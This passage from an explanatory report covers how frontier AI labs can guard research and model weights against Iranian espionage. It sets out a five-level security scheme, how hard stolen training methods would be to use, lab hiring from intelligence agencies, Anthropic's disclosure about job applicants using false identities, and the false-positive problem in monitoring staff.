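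The study's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five classes of attacking operation. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
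| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Encryption between compartments, travel rules, planted false information that helps trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, no remote work, living quarters on site |

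Most Iranian operations look like OC3, so a lab would need roughly ISL3 to stop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs could start implementing it now, although it would noticeably restrict how people work. Stopping Iran's best possible operation would probably take ISL4. Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that ISL4's soundproofed rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

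However, a stolen idea would be less useful to Iran than to China. A thief can use stolen weights as soon as they are loaded, but using a training method takes chips, data and skilled engineers. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of secret improvements would cut the requirement to an eighth. An eighth of what a frontier lab uses is still a lot of computing power for a country under sanctions, and other researchers might publish the same ideas in the meantime.

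Methods that improve a finished model are the exception. They are often cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models anyone can download. An Iranian team could plausibly apply a stolen method to an open-weight model it already uses for hacking. Iran could also sell or trade a stolen idea to a country with more chips, so the lab might lose its lead even if the theft did Iran itself little good.

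### What the labs are doing

The biggest AI companies have started to protect themselves much as governments do. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 *Financial Times* investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab's building is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

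OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director who warned in December that Iran's hackers were "hitting hard". He knows the threat from both government and an AI company, but his board seat also means he isn't a neutral judge of what AI does for hackers.

Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. It has also set up an advisory council on national security whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In its job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator*, Anthropic asks for experience in both technical and human investigations. Both help because a computer log can show that an engineer opened an unusual document, but seldom why.

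Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company sells shares to the American public, dates from 26 October. In an amended version that Constantin quotes, Anthropic told investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they were hired. Anthropic reported the use of false identities as something that had already happened, whereas companies usually include many hypothetical dangers in these filings.

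The quoted passage doesn't say who the applicants worked for. North Korea is the obvious suspect, given its record. Iran's hackers have used a false applicant to deliver malware, but no one has publicly reported catching an Iranian agent working at a lab. In-person interviews and reference checks would stop most applicants with false identities, but would do much less about a genuine employee who is bribed or threatened after being hired.

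Restricted offices make it harder to overhear or photograph research, and the cases behind the investigation include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. But office restrictions wouldn't have prevented the breaches at the suppliers Mercor and Mixpanel. A lab can reduce its exposure to supplier breaches by giving each supplier less data and deleting it sooner, which costs less than installing turnstiles and probably does more against Iran.

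Monitoring staff has a drawback too, because spies are rare and most of the people flagged will be innocent. If a lab has 5,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign state, and its system flags both of them along with 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 52 people, of whom 50 are innocent. If investigators tried to shorten that list by focusing on employees with family in Iran, they would be treating the people most exposed to Iranian threats as suspects, which would give those employees good reason not to report threats.
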